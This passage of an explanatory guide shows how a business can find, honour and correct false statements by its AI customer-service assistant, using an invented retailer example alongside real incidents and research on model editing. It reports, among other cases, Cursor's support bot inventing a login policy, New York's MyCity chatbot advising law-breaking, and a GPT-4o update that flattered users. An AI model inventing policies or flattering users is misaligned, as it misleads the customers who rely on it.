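5. Repair the cause.
6. Tell the customers who may have relied on the statement.
7. Put right what they lost.
8. Test that the error does not return.

Staff should stop the error before looking for its cause, because the search may take days, and meanwhile the assistant in the invented example gives false information to about 14 customers a day. They should also write to the affected customers without waiting for the repair, since some still have time to meet the real deadline.

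### Confirming the report and stopping the error

Complaints arrive by email, by phone, on social media and at the returns desk, so one named person should receive them all. In the Munich case, Google couldn't process the publishers' emailed complaint. It asked for more information three weeks later, according to PPC Land (2026).

The person reviewing a customer's claim opens the stored record of the answer and compares the promise with the rule in force on the customer's order date. If the retailer has already deleted the conversation, it should accept a plausible screenshot when the sum is small.

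To stop the error, the retailer can have a program insert the return period from the database. If that takes more than a day to set up, staff can answer questions about the return period themselves in the meantime. If 2,000 answers a week state a return period and each takes staff five minutes, the work would take about 167 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees.

The last resort is to switch off the assistant, or the faulty part of it. The parcel company DPD disabled the AI component of its chat system after a customer got it to swear and criticise the company (CX Network, *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations*).

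### Finding everyone who read it

A search for the false statement works better if it covers every stored answer about returning goods and compares the period or date each one gives with the order date. Searching for "60 days" would miss "two months" and "until 4 December", and would also find many correct replies to customers who ordered in September.

Staff can also use two different searches to estimate how many false answers they have missed. Suppose a program finds 400 false answers sent since 1 October, a model judge finds 456, and 320 appear on both lists. The judge found 80% of the program's list (320 of 400). If it also found 80% of all the false answers, there were 570 in total (456 ÷ 0.8). The two lists together contain 536, so both searches missed about 34. The real number is higher if both searches tend to miss the same wordings.

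The retailer can't write to customers it hasn't found, but it can tell the returns desk to expect them. The search should also cover customers who were told they had less time to return an item than they did. A customer who ordered in September and read "30 days" may have kept boots she could have returned, and she has no reason to complain because she doesn't know she lost anything.

### Whether to honour the promise

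The retailer should accept the headphones and refund the postage, because the assistant promised both and the customer had no reason to doubt it. In *AI Gone Wild*, a commentary on the Air Canada case, the law firm Manatt says a company will most likely be bound by its chatbot's advice. It recommends a formal procedure for staff when that advice conflicts with official policy. The retailer's procedure should let the returns desk pay such refunds without asking a manager.

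Honouring the promise is also cheap. If a fifth of the 536 customers return something late, the retailer receives about 107 returns. It gets the goods back, so if each returned item loses €40 in resale value, the total cost is about €4,300.

The retailer could instead honor the mistaken 60-day return period only for customers whom a correction would harm. A customer who read "60 days" after buying, and who still has two weeks left to return the goods, loses little if the retailer corrects the mistake now. A customer who read it before buying may have bought the goods because of it, and a correction doesn't undo the purchase. Sorting customers this way would take staff time and save little, so it is simpler to accept every return until the date the assistant gave.

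*The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes an assistant that generated a coupon code for an 80% discount, which it had no authority to offer. The customer paid a deposit on a large order and quoted the code. The owner refunded the deposit, cancelled the order and explained that the code was invalid. Whether the business is bound by the offer may depend on apparent authority, the legal doctrine that a business can be bound by someone it appears to have authorised. A customer can reasonably believe an assistant that promises a 60-day return period, but an 80% discount should make her suspicious.

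Other false statements can't be honoured. If the assistant wrote that gloves contain no latex and they do, the retailer has to warn the buyers at once, by phone if possible.

The message to customers should repeat the false statement, so that they recognise it, and then give the correct rule and what the retailer will do. For example, the retailer could write, "On 19 October our assistant told you that you had 60 days to return your headphones. The correct period was 30 days. Because of our mistake, we will accept them until 4 December and refund your postage." The retailer shouldn't ask customers to prove they relied on the answer.

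### Matching the repair to the cause

The answer record usually shows which of several causes led the model to say 60 days. For each cause, the table lists a repair and something that repair could break.

| Cause | Repair | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The document store still held September's returns page | Delete the copy and rebuild the search index | September orders still get 60 days |
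| The search missed the current page | Look up the rule by subject and order date | Other questions still find the right pages |
| The model misread the current page | State the order dates in the passage, or have a program insert the period | The rest of the reply agrees with the inserted period |
| The model repeated the customer's own "60 days" | Add an instruction to correct mistaken assumptions | The assistant doesn't contradict customers who are right |
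| No rule covered the question | Have the policy's owner write one | The new rule doesn't conflict with another |
| Errors began with a new model or new instructions | Return to the earlier version | Faults that the update had fixed don't come back |
| The model keeps ignoring correct passages | Change the model, or have its developer retrain it | Everything, using the full test set |

Retraining is the last option because it is slow, can alter answers on unrelated subjects, and is often impossible for an operator that rents a finished model. Returning to an earlier version is much faster, but it is possible only if the retailer or its vendor has kept the old instructions and settings and the developer still runs the old model.

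Staff should make one repair at a time where they can. If they delete a document, rewrite the instructions and change the model all at once, they won't know which change fixed the error or caused a new one.

### Why blocking a name or phrase is crude

An operator can also stop a false statement with a filter that blocks any answer containing a certain name or phrase. The filter takes minutes to set up, and nobody needs to know what caused the false statement.

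In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever an answer would have included the name "David Mayer". The same happened with Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain and a few others. An article reproduced by the AI Incident Database attributes this to a hard-coded filter that stops the model's output before the user receives it. Hood, an Australian mayor, had complained in 2023 about false statements by ChatGPT and settled with OpenAI out of court, according to *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Willison, 2024).

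The reason for filtering the other names is less certain. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* describes the explanations as speculation. Benj Edwards, who wrote the original article, replied in the comments that the filter dated from April 2023, after the settlement with Hood, and was meant to prevent false statements about people.

The filter applied regardless of context, so it also blocked true statements and anything about other people with the same name. It didn't change the model either. Willison notes that the problem affected only the ChatGPT apps, and companies using the model through OpenAI's programming interface got answers as usual. OpenAI later unblocked "David Mayer", but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that several other names were still blocked.

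A filter on "60 days" would work badly for the invented retailer. Until 29 November it would block correct answers to customers who ordered in September, and it would miss the same period written as "two months". A filter works better for a damaging claim about a named person, because the harm is serious and a shop's assistant rarely needs to discuss that person.

### Editing one fact inside a model

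Retraining a model to change one fact is expensive, so researchers have developed methods that directly change selected numerical settings in the model. The goal is to change its answer to one question without changing the rest of its behavior.

Tests of an edited model usually check whether it gives the corrected answer when the question is reworded, whether its answers about neighbouring facts stay the same, and whether it can still do unrelated work such as writing computer programs. *FisherEdit* (2026), which presents an editing method, runs all three tests. It makes edits in batches of 100 without restoring the original model between batches, because damage from successive edits can build up.

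*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that model edits succeed less often when they are scored under conditions closer to real use. On one set of questions, the success rate of an established method called ROME fell from 96% under the usual scoring to 74%, and from 81% to 66% when the questions were reworded. The rate for another method, MEND, fell from 97% to 29%. These were single edits, each made to a fresh copy of the model.

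It is also hard to define what an edit should change. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses the example of a player who changes teams. Facts that depend on the team should change too, but the player's nationality should not. The paper finds that when the facts that should stay the same are stored close to each other or to the edited fact, even a modest edit can corrupt them. For the retailer, changing 60 days to 30 should also change the last date for returns, but not the warranty length or the 60 days for September orders.

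*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) teaches models new facts through stories that give the background. Isolated statements worked clearly worse, especially when a question required the model to apply the new fact. The paper also describes two drawbacks of leaving the model unchanged and supplying the fact with each question, as retrieval does: the update is lost whenever retrieval fails, and the supplied fact can disturb answers to unrelated questions.

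Supplying the fact is still better for a returns policy, because staff can read the entry, change it in a minute and make it depend on the order date. None of this is practical with a model's weights.

### Cursor's invented login policy

*A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes an incident at Anysphere, the company that makes the programming assistant Cursor. In April 2025, Cursor users were logged out when they switched between devices, and some wrote to customer support. An AI system called "Sam" replied by email that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy, but no such policy existed. A user posted about it on the forums Hacker News and Reddit, and customers began reporting that they had cancelled their subscriptions.

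Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised on both forums and wrote, "We have no such policy." According to a report in The Register, quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, the company refunded the developer who had raised the issue and began labelling AI replies to support emails. It also fixed the logouts, apparently caused by a fault that created unwanted sessions on slow connections.

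The company corrected the statement in public and fixed the fault that had prompted the questions. The false answer had hidden the fault, because customers who believed the policy was real had no reason to report a bug. But the only refund Truell mentioned went to the person who had complained in public, although others had received the same explanation. Labelling the replies also doesn't stop the assistant from inventing another policy.

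### New York City's chatbot for businesses

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners check the city's rules. In 2024, journalists from The Markup and THE CITY tested it and found that it advised businesses to break the law. It told them they could take a cut of employees' tips. It also told them they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with housing vouchers.

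New York City kept the chatbot running. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) quotes Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, who mentioned the Air Canada case at a panel and added, "That can't happen to government." Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU Tandon's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

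Officials improved some of the chatbot's answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions it would accept. They also added a notice telling users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice, although business owners were using it to find out what the law required.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it as a possible budget saving of around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that by 4 February the city had taken it down, with a message that the "beta test has ended". That was 22 months after the journalists reported that it was still online.

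MyCity is the clearest case of failing to stop a chatbot from repeating false statements, since the city knew about specific unlawful advice and could have switched the chatbot off the same day. Closing the chatbot also doesn't correct the advice it already gave. An employer who read in 2023 that he could keep part of his workers' tips may still be doing so if nobody has told him otherwise.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

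On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. This was a fault of behaviour more than a single false statement, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the correction in unusual detail.

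OpenAI monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI had to keep the service stable. An operator can likewise make a quick partial fix first, then a slower complete one.

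User feedback had also helped cause the problem. The update's training included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI concluded that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Users in a small trial before release seemed to like the new model. Results from the prepared tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model even though a few expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off.

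User feedback was therefore misleading before release but useful afterwards, because counting approving clicks can't reveal a fault that users enjoy, while someone reading users' comments may notice it. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy, treating behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, and promising to announce even small updates. A customer found the error at Cursor, and journalists found the one in New York. Only OpenAI was checking systematically at the time, and it limited the exposure to a few days.

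### The right to have false personal data corrected

A false statement about a person can also break data-protection law. Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected without undue delay. "You have returned eleven items this year" is personal data, unlike a general return period, so the customer can demand a correction if the retailer's assistant gets it wrong.

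The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI under these rules. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. Christakis, in *AI Hallucinations and the GDPR*, presumes this was noyb's founder, Max Schrems. noyb said OpenAI refused to rectify or erase the data because correcting it was not possible (The Star, *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint*, 2024).

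In March 2025, noyb (2025) complained to the Norwegian regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely stated that he murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third, alongside real details of his life. OpenAI has since updated the model, and it no longer makes the claim. But noyb argues that the false information may still be in the system, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*. noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and retrain the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results.

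OpenAI has explained its difficulty most fully in a different dispute, about a person's right to see their data. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI said its training data isn't linked to identities or indexed by person. It said it could search the data for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but that this wouldn't find everything about someone. It offered to filter the complainant's verified details out of future training. The complainant didn't reply to the regulator's last letter, and the case closed without a ruling.

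The technical argument is largely right. Research on editing confirms that changing one fact in a model is unreliable, and the training data may contain nothing to correct, because a model can compose a false statement that appears nowhere in the data. OpenAI could still correct what users read by supplying the right birth date or by blocking a false accusation, as it seems to have done for Hood. Regulators have not yet decided whether that satisfies the law or whether the model itself must be changed.

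A prior question is whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data. Meyerdierks and Jansen (2026), in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argue that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. An accusation of murder that gives someone's full name and true details about his family appears factual.

Neither complaint has produced a decision. Ireland's Data Protection Commission now handles the Norwegian one, which noyb still listed as pending in November 2026. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* reports that the Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement in the other case and then decided that it was not solely responsible for the case, and that the Irish regulator passed the case to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The case list in noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* shows that this complaint was still pending after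 two years and five months.

In the most recent major outcome, on 18 March 2026, a court in Rome annulled a €15 million fine that the Italian authority had imposed on OpenAI over ChatGPT, mainly concerning transparency, age checks, a data breach and the legal basis for training. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes it as the only final GDPR decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch period. The court had not yet published its reasons, and the authority could still appeal. Pressure from regulators has still had some effect. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a training opt-out and age verification.

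An ordinary operator shouldn't rely on this slow enforcement or on the argument about models. The retailer's order records do have an index by person, so the retailer can find and correct a wrong entry and tell the customer it has done so.

### Showing that the correction worked

Asking the assistant the original question once more is a weak test of a repair because, as Rao and colleagues point out, AI systems typically give varying outputs for the same input. If 100 of the retailer's 2,000 weekly answers about return periods were false, the error rate was 5%. With no repair at all, the chance of ten correct answers in a row would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance of 60 correct answers in a row would be about 5%.

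The questions should vary in wording, and some should have answers that the repair must not change. The table shows a few such questions, asked before the September rule expires.

| Test question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| "I ordered headphones on 5 October. How long can I return them?" | Until 4 November |
| "I know I have 60 days for the headphones I ordered on 5 October, but where do I send them?" | The period was 30 days, and here is the address |
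| "Is two months all right for an October order?" | No, 30 days |
| "I ordered boots on 30 September. What's my last day?" | 29 November |
| "How long is the warranty on these headphones?" | The same as before the repair |

If 300 different questions produce no false answer, the error rate on questions like these is probably below 1%. Asking 30 questions ten times each is weaker evidence, because the model may answer a question the same way all ten times. The retailer should keep the questions and ask them again whenever the model, instructions or documents change.

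Customers will still ask questions that the test didn't cover. Two or three weeks after the repair, a program should therefore compare every return period in live answers with the database, and staff should read a random sample of 300 answers about returns. Even if they find no errors, up to about 20 false answers a week could remain. A fall in complaints isn't enough to show that the repair worked. Staff should draw another sample after the September rule expires on 30 November.

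The retailer should also check that its correction reached people. If 40 of the 536 emails bounce, it can send those customers letters. It should also confirm that the returns desk is accepting the late parcels and that the customer with the headphones has received her refund.
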